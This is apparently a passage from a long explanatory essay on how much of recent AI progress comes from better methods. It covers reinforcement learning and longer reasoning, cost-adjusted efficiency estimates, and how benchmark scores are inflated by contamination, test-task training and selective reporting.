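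The later experiments support Gwern on the technical point. A difference in exponents is more than a tweak, and a handicap that grows with compute would have discouraged anyone from building larger recurrent models. However, the LSTMs in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments kept improving along a power law rather than stalling, though they were all smaller than the LSTMs that faltered on the 2020 graph. If the power law had continued, a 352-fold handicap would have amounted to about four years of growth in compute at 4.1 times a year. The slower training of LSTMs on parallel chips would have made that long delay even longer. The estimate also assumes that companies would have kept raising their budgets for a method with worse returns, which Gwern doubted.

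Ho and colleagues provide some support for Christiano's view of the overall trend. They tested whether progress sped up at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. It looked much faster after the start of 2017 than before, but the difference was small for the other dates, and they didn't regard this as strong evidence of a break. Their data are too noisy to exclude one, however. A gain that starts at about 8 in small models and grows with compute could also look smooth in the records, because laboratories increased their compute gradually.

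The success of newer designs makes it more important which alternative history we compare the transformer against. Linear attention brought back the fixed-size memory of recurrent networks and can compete at scale, at least when combined with full attention, so a recurrent network that used parallel chips well was possible. But linear attention came after 2017 and borrowed heavily from the transformer. Scaling experiments can't measure how soon someone would have found it without the transformer.

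## Gains from reinforcement learning and longer computation per answer

Since late 2024, much of the progress has come from further training after pretraining and longer computation before each answer, both of which counts of architectural gains leave out. If the critics were right that little of importance has appeared since about 2018, these methods would add little or date from before then.

### From continuing text to solving problems

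A newly pretrained model only continues text. Given the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue", it may well produce another exam question, since exam questions often come in lists. Instruction tuning fixes this by further training the model to predict the next token, on a smaller collection of text in which a good answer follows each request.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two of the model's answers to the same request and choose the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many reasoning tasks don't need a reward model, because a program can check the result.

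*ReSyn* (2026) describes the resulting method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as a loop. The software draws a question that comes with a checking program, and the model writes several solutions. The checker gives each solution a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it isn't. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct solutions more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, and repeats the process with another question.

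In the most common version, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training compares each solution's reward with the average for its batch. Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are right. The average reward is 0.25, so before any rescaling each right solution counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all eight are wrong, each counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which is least likely in fields its earlier training barely covered.

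Solutions that work through the steps and go back over them pass more often, so training favours them and the model's working gets longer, even though the reward doesn't prescribe a way of reasoning. Length helps because the network does a limited amount of computation for each token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of working runs the network 10,000 times before it answers, and each run can use the intermediate results already written.

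### A tenfold gain on some tests

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first prominent model of this kind. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely starting point, would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against their pretraining compute, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science exam, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute.

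Other tests and pairs of models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave gains of 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. Training the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute than training the models they came from.

Ho and Berg's estimate relies partly on guesses. They had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Their curve also attributes all improvement between GPT models to compute, including improvement from better pretraining methods. This overstates the effect of compute, so the estimated gain may be too low.

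The gain also depended heavily on the task. About a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Scores improved a lot in competition mathematics but barely in creative writing or guessing where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning training helps most where answers are easy to check. Most benchmarks consist of such tasks, so the average gain across benchmarks may be larger than the gain in ordinary use.

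Even so, a tenfold gain is sizable. It is about as large as the gain Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues credited to the transformer, though far smaller than the 352-fold advantage that the MIT experiments implied at 2023 budgets. The comparison is rough because both transformer figures are based on loss, while this one is based on test scores.

It is harder to say whether this combination was new. Its ingredients predate 2018, since the basic mathematics of this kind of reinforcement learning dates from 1992 and PPO, one of its most popular algorithms, from 2017. But attention was also older than the transformer, so anyone who counts the transformer as a new idea should probably count this combination too.

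### How much the longer answers contribute

Ho and Berg attributed roughly half of the gain to the training and half to longer thinking, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet still beat its predecessor with extended thinking switched off. Even in that mode, however, it wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the apparent training gain came from longer answers.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord separated the gain from training from the gain from longer answers. He plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them. The gap between that line and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, measured at the older model's answer length, is the gain from training alone. The rest of the rise came from longer answers.

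| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

This comparison covers only one pair of models, and a straight line can't be right near 0% or 100%, although Ord found that S-shaped curves gave a similar picture. There is also no unique way to divide the credit between training and longer answers. Ord stresses that reinforcement learning taught the model to make good use of up to 30 times as many tokens, so the second column of gains needed both. The division matters most for costs, because a developer pays for training once, but someone has to pay for the extra tokens every time the model answers.

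### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Developers can also scale up the reinforcement learning itself. To estimate the returns, Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The score rose from about 20% to about 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

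A later OpenAI chart fits this, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000-fold from early o1 to o3. Ord combined his ratio with outside estimates that 100 times more pretraining is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute. Matching a step between GPT generations would therefore take about a million times more reinforcement learning.

The early gains nevertheless required little extra compute, because developers had been using almost none for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning grows from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, total training compute rises by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equal amounts in July 2025. Ord thought one more jump beyond GPT-5 was possible before further gains required far more total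 compute.

In its reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepted that longer answers account for much of the benefit but called the evidence on reinforcement learning thin. There were few data points, and Ord had to infer the scale because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one set of smaller experiments, an improved method had more than twice the slope of the standard one, which would be enough to close the gap Ord found.

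The way performance rises with reinforcement learning compute is another reason for caution. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the first large systematic study of this relationship, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 chip-hours and fitted S-shaped curves to the results. A slope measured in the steep middle of such a curve overstates how quickly performance improves at either end.

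Scores on benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-2 have kept rising since Ord wrote. But companies publish too little about their training budgets for outsiders to tell whether he underestimated the returns or the gains came from elsewhere. His ratio is best read as a rough description of OpenAI's first two reasoning models on competition mathematics.

### Cheaper scores, dearer records

If newer models score higher partly because they use more computation on each question, a fair comparison has to include cost. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) recovered price lists from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark to get the cost of the whole test. This avoids the common error of comparing only prices per token, since a reasoning model can cost less per token but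 more per answer.

They then estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given score fell, using the models that were the best value at release. SWE-bench Verified, the third test in the table, measures how well models fix bugs in real software.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost at a fixed score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
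| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The last interval includes values below 1, so the data on software are compatible with no fall at all.

Prices can also fall because chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. To remove the second effect, the team looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and run, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After also correcting for cheaper hardware, the team found about a 3-fold yearly improvement, which it attributes to better methods. This figure depends on the choice of models. When all open-weight models are included, not just those offering the best value, the corrected figure for GPQA Diamond is 0.85, a slight deterioration, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.7.

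Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can occur at once. For example, if the price of computation falls tenfold but the next record takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Controlling for cost roughly halved the rate of progress on GPQA Diamond among the best-value models. On the other two tests, record scores rose only 12% and 14% faster than the cost-adjusted trend. Gundlach and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning may have helped more with mathematics and software, without directly raising the cost of each answer. On Mock AIME, a ten-cent run matched the score of a one-dollar run from about three months earlier.

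The costs Ord describes are real but fall quickly. In an example Epoch AI gives from FrontierMath, scoring about 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which may explain part of the measured fall.

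### New ability, or ability drawn out?

nostalgebraist's claim that bigger models mostly do more reliably what smaller ones did occasionally has a close relative here. Reinforcement learning may only make a model produce, at the first attempt, solutions that it could already have produced after many.

Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k. The model attempts each problem *k* times and gets credit if any attempt is correct. If its chance of success on one attempt is *p*, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In a hypothetical example, a base model, which has had only pretraining, solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Further training raises its success rate to 60% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second.

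| | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | 92% |
| Trained model | 30% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it has enough.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama with versions that had gone through reinforcement learning. The trained versions scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

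Because a model with hundreds of guesses can hit the right number by luck, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME problems, the reasoning was valid in five of six clear cases from the base model and four of six from the trained one. Luck is also an unlikely explanation in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

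They also checked how probable the trained models' solutions were according to the base models, and concluded that the base models could already have produced them. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, let the weaker model solve problems it could not solve before.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) raises two problems with experiments like these. First, scores at neighbouring values of *k* come from the same samples, so separate margins of error at each point can't establish that two curves cross. A proper test measures the difference between the models on the same questions across the whole range of *k*. Second, base models tend to ramble, so a tight limit on answer length cuts off more of their answers. This can create a crossing by putting the base model behind at one attempt when it otherwise wouldn't be, or hide one by lowering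 its score at many attempts.

Other researchers dispute the conclusion itself. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) makes the opposite claim in its title about training that presents tasks in a chosen order. Order could plausibly help because a model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, but practice on easier problems can raise its success rate enough for it to start learning from the harder one. Epoch AI also holds that more reinforcement learning has let models complete tasks, including many in METR's collection, that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute.

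Part of the disagreement is about what counts as being able to solve a problem. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would include a correct solution, but they reply that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. Longer tasks can require far more. If a job needs ten decisions and a base model gets each one right a tenth of the time, it succeeds once in ten billion attempts, so nobody would see it finish the job even though it can get each step right some of the time. Training that raises its accuracy on each decision to 90% would bring the success rate to 35%.

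For small open models on school and competition mathematics, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning draws out abilities the base model already had. It can't support the same conclusion for the largest commercial systems, which have had much more reinforcement learning, on longer tasks, and whose base versions outsiders usually can't sample. Even if training only drew out an existing ability, the gain would be no less useful, because someone who asks a base model for a proof and gets 128 attempts, one of them valid, still has to find the valid one.

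### Why estimates of recent efficiency gains differ

These gains affect how fast the methods appear to be improving. The 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues works out to roughly a 3-fold improvement a year. It used data up to 2023 and covered only pretraining, measured by loss. Later estimates use benchmark scores and are higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model, the approach behind Epoch's Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

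*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute, *k* is the benefit of more compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise from compute alone would mean multiplying it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

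This result is sensitive to the exponent, *k*. The Llama 2 models gave a *k* of 0.20 and a yearly gain of 4-fold, while the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12 and 20-fold. When *k* is smaller, compute appears to help less, so the formula attributes more of the progress to methods. With only four models in each generation, the full range of estimates for the yearly gain was 1-fold to 50-fold.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, used a more direct method. For a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the researcher measured how fast the least training compute any model had used to reach each score fell over time. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average using the researcher's own weights was about 60-fold. Estimates for individual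 scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* attributed its high estimate to Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people think these models used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which would make them easy to overtake. Removing both lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The commenter then withdrew the claim that the two models drove the result, but still called the method unreliable. The researcher's own overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

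| Estimate | What stays fixed | Compute counted | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss | Pretraining | about 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | Training | about 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI, 2025 | Average benchmark score | Mostly pretraining | 16- to 60-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2025 | Score on one benchmark | Inference, through prices | about 3-fold |

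Much of the spread in estimates comes from whether they use loss or benchmark scores. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's answers to mathematics problems without improving its predictions of web text, so an estimate based on loss misses the gain. An estimate based on benchmark scores includes it, along with any gain from training aimed at the benchmarks themselves.

Counting only training compute pushes the estimates up further. A reasoning model that matches a larger model with a tenth of the training compute looks ten times as efficient, even if it writes 30 times as many tokens per answer. Distillation has a similar effect, because the student's total leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. The Rosetta Stone estimate excludes models known to be distilled, while the MIRI estimate includes them. Help from existing models should count when estimating how soon a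 smaller company can copy today's best model, but not when estimating how fast the best models would improve on fixed compute.

A one-off gain can also be mistaken for a steady annual rate. Suppose pretraining methods improved 3-fold a year for two years and reasoning training added a single tenfold gain. The total is 90-fold, or about 9.5-fold a year, which is within the range of the Rosetta Stone estimate. Projecting that rate forward assumes another tenfold gain every two years, on top of the pretraining improvements.

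Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures of 3- to 4-fold a year, but one covers pretraining, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one is the price-based figure for inference.

The uncertainty matters most for forecasts of what happens if AI systems take over AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether such research could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and people. Its central estimate is that the amount of work done per unit of inference compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. This estimate relies on the same price data as Gundlach and colleagues' figure. In the paper's simulations, knowing this growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all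 the other inputs together.

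## Gains from training towards the test

Estimates of algorithmic progress are higher when researchers use benchmark scores instead of loss. One possible reason is that developers have trained their models with the benchmarks in mind. They can do this in several ways, which affect a model's abilities differently.

Contamination can raise a model's score without improving its ability, because a model that has seen a question with its answer may recall the answer without being able to work it out. *BYOB* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI found GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce SWE-bench Verified bug fixes from memory when given a task's ID and a brief hint.

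Training on the test task adds an ability, though perhaps a narrow one. A model that has practised on 100,000 multiple-choice questions gets better at multiple choice, including on questions it has never seen. That is useful to anyone who wants multiple-choice questions answered, but the higher score misleads people who take it as a measure of knowledge.

Finally, a developer can test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. To the extent that the versions' scores differ by luck, the published score overstates the model's ability.

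### Copies and lookalikes

Developers can search their own training data for copies of test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and problems with the same meaning. Such a check can catch copying and close paraphrase in the new training tasks. It doesn't cover the underlying model's pretraining text, and it isn't meant to catch ordinary practice on the same kind of task.

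*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) also distinguishes contamination from what it calls "biased overtraining" on a task. But "cheating" is a strong word for overtraining, because a developer can do it just by choosing which web pages to train on, without writing any practice questions.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) makes that choice deliberately. The researchers scored a sample of web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trained a small classifier to recognise the top tenth, and used it to filter the whole collection, keeping 10% of the text. They reported a compute-equivalent gain of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing collection. When they aimed the filter at benchmarks other than the ones they tested, it still did at least as well as the alternatives. This suggests that some of the gain from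 training on text that resembles one test carries over to others, so not all of it is inflation.

### The same preparation for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this kind of preparation had contributed to progress. They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023. Around then, developers' reports began to mention practices such as mixing instructions into the pretraining text, or choosing the mixture by its benchmark results. They tested the models on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted

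*A* = *r* + α max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N*,

where *A* is accuracy, *r* is the score from guessing, *C* is pretraining compute and *c* is the point at which scores start to rise. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material for each test and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. Older models, some of which had scored no better than guessing, improved a great deal, while newer ones improved little. The newer models' remaining lead was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero on both tests.

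The team changed the form of the questions to find out what the newer models had been better at. In the usual form of MMLU, the prompt lists four answers and the model picks one. In the cloze form, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable, so the model never has to choose from a list. Cloze is the usual form for HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and for the ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI.

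| Test and form | Newer models' lead at equal compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | about 7 points |
| MMLU, cloze | small, not significant |
| ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, cloze | small, not significant |
| ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, multiple choice | large, roughly as on MMLU |
| All three, multiple choice, after equal practice | small, not significant |

Contamination explains this pattern poorly, since a model that had memorised the facts in MMLU's questions should have kept some advantage in either form. The team also reproduced the lead deliberately by training some older models on the task. These models beat otherwise identical ones by slightly more than the newer models had beaten the older ones, and the difference disappeared once both groups had been trained on the task.

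For MMLU, this is strong evidence that the newer models were mostly better at multiple choice and didn't know much more. The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because the practice material, some 200 million tokens of worked mathematics, can teach a model mathematics as well as the format of the test. Even if the newer models really had learned more school mathematics, the same practice could have taught it to the older ones and erased the lead. The experiment does show for certain that the lead took very little compute to reproduce.

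Equal practice also reduced the measured progress at the frontier. Before it, the best scores at each level of compute had risen substantially since November 2023. Afterwards, the improvement was about a sixth as large. But this comparison leaves out reductions in the compute needed to run a model. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with similar pretraining compute and about a ninth of the parameters, so it needed much less compute to run.

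Practice also lowered the amount of training at which ability seemed to appear. Older models scored no better than guessing on MMLU until training reached about 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice questions, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰. A late jump in scores like those in the GPT-3 graphs can therefore come partly from learning the required answer format.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models and on five harder benchmarks. All of these models came before the large-scale reinforcement learning of late 2024.

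### Does the correction work for reasoning models?

Competition mathematics often has no official practice set, and the choice of training material affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model on 1,000 examples from different collections. Its score on MATH-500, a 500-problem version of MATH, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

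Wang and Heckel proposed training a model on the test's own questions without the answers. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer, to learn what is expected. It then attempts each test question many times, and the software treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it. This works only if the model already tends to give the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. To check whether models were just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained them on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

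In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with extra reasoning training beat the base model by an average of 27 points. The gap almost disappeared after every model had gone through the same practice, but versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept a consistent lead. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation added abilities in small models, while reinforcement learning mostly drew out existing ones.

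Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the reported gains come from familiarity with the task, not from better reasoning. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because the practice they gave the base model was itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. It's not surprising that the base model caught up with models that had received such training earlier.

The choice of model is also a problem. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed the rest exactly for more than half of them. It completed none exactly on a test published after the model. Qwen's results on MATH-500 may therefore reflect both contamination and familiarity. However, Wang and Heckel saw a similar narrowing with Llama models.

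Unfamiliarity with a test can also make a model look worse than it is. On a benchmark for diagnosing hospital cases from patients' histories and test results, base models did poorly at first, but after practice they were about as accurate as doctors.

### Can benchmarks still rank models?

Two members of the 2024 team later helped study whether equal preparation makes benchmark rankings of models agree. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, both as released and after fine-tuning each model on each benchmark's training set. This required 1,464 fine-tuned models.

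Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of pairs of models they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Its average across pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 before preparation to 0.76 after. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs of models before preparation and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics tests, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

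After preparation, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. A base model's loss on ordinary text before preparation also predicted its scores afterwards. This suggests that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from differences in preparation. But most of the 24 tests were multiple choice, and the team had dropped six candidate tests because of anomalies in fine-tuning, such as a lack of improvement in many models. The models also ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and models that differ 200-fold in size are easier to rank than models with similar abilities.

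The ranking after preparation shows a model's potential, which is useful to a company that plans to train it further, but someone who uses the model as released needs the ordinary score.

Moritz Hardt, who worked on both papers, thinks model rankings are the main thing benchmarks have established. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), he points out that accuracy figures rarely carry over from one image set to another, even a similar one, but the order of the models usually does. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a deliberately noisy collection that resembles ImageNet only in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

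Hardt argues that language models threaten even the rankings. Nobody outside a company knows how well it has prepared its model for the test. Benchmarks now also combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to the comparison can change the order of the strongest. And when models become better than the people marking them, testers may have to use other models as judges, which are biased towards their own answers. Even the best statistical correction for that bias then helps no more than doubling the number of human markings would. Preparing all models equally addresses only the first of these problems. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine summed up his position as that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

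Even a perfect ranking would leave the speed of progress open, because it gives the order of two models without the distance between them.

### New questions, altered questions

A more direct test for contamination is to write new questions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write about 1,200 problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI, and matched them to the originals in difficulty and number of steps. Some models scored up to 13 points lower on the new problems in the first version of the study, and up to 8 points lower in the revised version. Most of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop.

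Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization contributed, but the correlation was moderate, so memorization probably wasn't the whole explanation. The two sets may also differ slightly in difficulty despite the matching. For a model that scores 70%, chance alone could produce a gap of three or four points between tests of this size. Like ARC Prize's comparison of public and semi-private scores, this comparison can't detect training on the test task.

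For GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In another variant, GSM-NoOp, they added a remark that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis he picks on Sunday are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total.

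| Test | What changed | Largest drop reported | A leading model of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM1k | new problems in the same style | 8 points (13 in the first version) | little or none |
| GSM-Symbolic | new names and numbers | about 9 points | GPT-4o, 0.3 points |
| GSM-NoOp | an irrelevant remark | about 65 points | o1-preview, 17.5 points |

The Apple team also stressed how much scores varied from one generated set to the next. Some of this variation is chance, since a model that solves 70% of such problems will typically score four or five points above or below that on any 100 of them. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. The drops on GSM-NoOp are too large for either explanation, but they aren't evidence that the model had memorised the original questions. School problems rarely contain useless details, so the model may have learned to use every number it is given,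 which is a different weakness.

The best models get nearly all of GSM8K right, so newer models have had to be tested on harder mathematics. MathArena, a project begun in 2025, runs models on competition problems as soon as the organisers publish them. Its founders reported that many models did better on the 2024 AIME than their results on newer competitions would predict, often by 10 to 20 points, and took this as a sign of contamination. The strongest models still did well on new problems. A year of the AIME has only 30 questions, so each question is worth more than three points. Near-copies of some of the 2025 questions were also online before the competition.

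In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang and colleagues changed difficult MATH problems just enough that the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. Some of this drop may come from models applying memorised methods where they don't fit, but the altered problems are also harder, so the drop is an upper limit on the effect of memorisation.

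Among 2026 models, the most striking drop on a newer test is GPT-5.6's much lower score on ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-2. But the two tests differ in more than their questions, so the gap can't be used to estimate score inflation. Once new questions are public, later models may also train on them. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* describes a test that addresses this with dated editions for 2025 and 2026, built from recent scientific papers. Its tasks include putting passages in order and filling in missing text. A model may do worse on these than on a public exam for reasons unrelated to leaks, so it is best to compare scores between editions.

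These results suggest that contamination has a fairly small effect on the best models' scores in school mathematics and a larger effect on some weaker models' scores. They don't establish the size of the effect for current models across benchmarks in general. Developers with the most compute may need memorised answers less, but SWE-bench Verified shows that frontier models can memorise answers too.

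### The best of 27

LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has no fixed questions to leak. Users type whatever they like and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. These ratings matter commercially, and in a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Nick Heiner described people betting millions of dollars on them in prediction markets.

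In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 tuned for conversation took second place. Geeky Gadgets notes that this version was not available to the public. The public version later came 32nd.

The same month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the Llama 4 release, and that developers could choose which results to make public. To see the effect of this choice, suppose a company submits several identical copies of a model, and each gets 3,000 votes against opponents of equal strength. Chance moves a copy's win rate by about 0.9 percentage points, since √(0.25/3,000) is 0.009. Near an even match, one percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so each rating has a typical error of 6.3 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest rating is on average too high by the following amounts.

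| Copies tested | Expected excess of the best rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 9.8 |
| 27 | about 13 |

With only 300 votes per copy, the excess for 27 copies would be about 40 points. Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this with two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where several of them worked. The copies' ratings differed by 17 points.

The site's operators replied that any developer could test models privately, that they had announced the policy a year earlier, and that a model's rating keeps changing as new votes arrive after its release. They also disputed some of the study's figures, including the share of open models on the site. The point about new votes is a good answer if the variants differ only by luck. If a lucky copy has 3,000 votes before its release and receives 27,000 afterwards, only a tenth of its excess rating remains, which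 is 1.3 points in the example with 27 copies.

If the variants really differ, a company that tries 27 styles and releases the one voters like best will keep its advantage however many people vote. The operators consider this legitimate, since it gives users a model they prefer. But voters tend to favour confident, wordy answers, even wrong ones, so the preferred version may not be the most capable.

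The study also found that companies had unequal access to the votes and prompts. It estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In an experiment, adding this kind of data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Training on the test task in this way probably matters more than luck.

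Selection can distort ordinary benchmarks more, because they often have few questions and nobody adds new ones after release. If a model solves half the questions in a 30-question competition on average, its score on a single run has a typical error of 9 percentage points. Reporting the best of five runs would overstate its score by about 11 points on average.

### Why hidden tests wear out too

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and found that those with private test data did not stay useful for longer than public ones, even though keeping test data private should make contamination harder. They classed 29 of the 60 as highly saturated. Older benchmarks were more often saturated, at 55% of those over five years old compared with 43% of those under two, but the trend was not statistically significant.

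Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the expected error in that gap:

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅)/*SE*.

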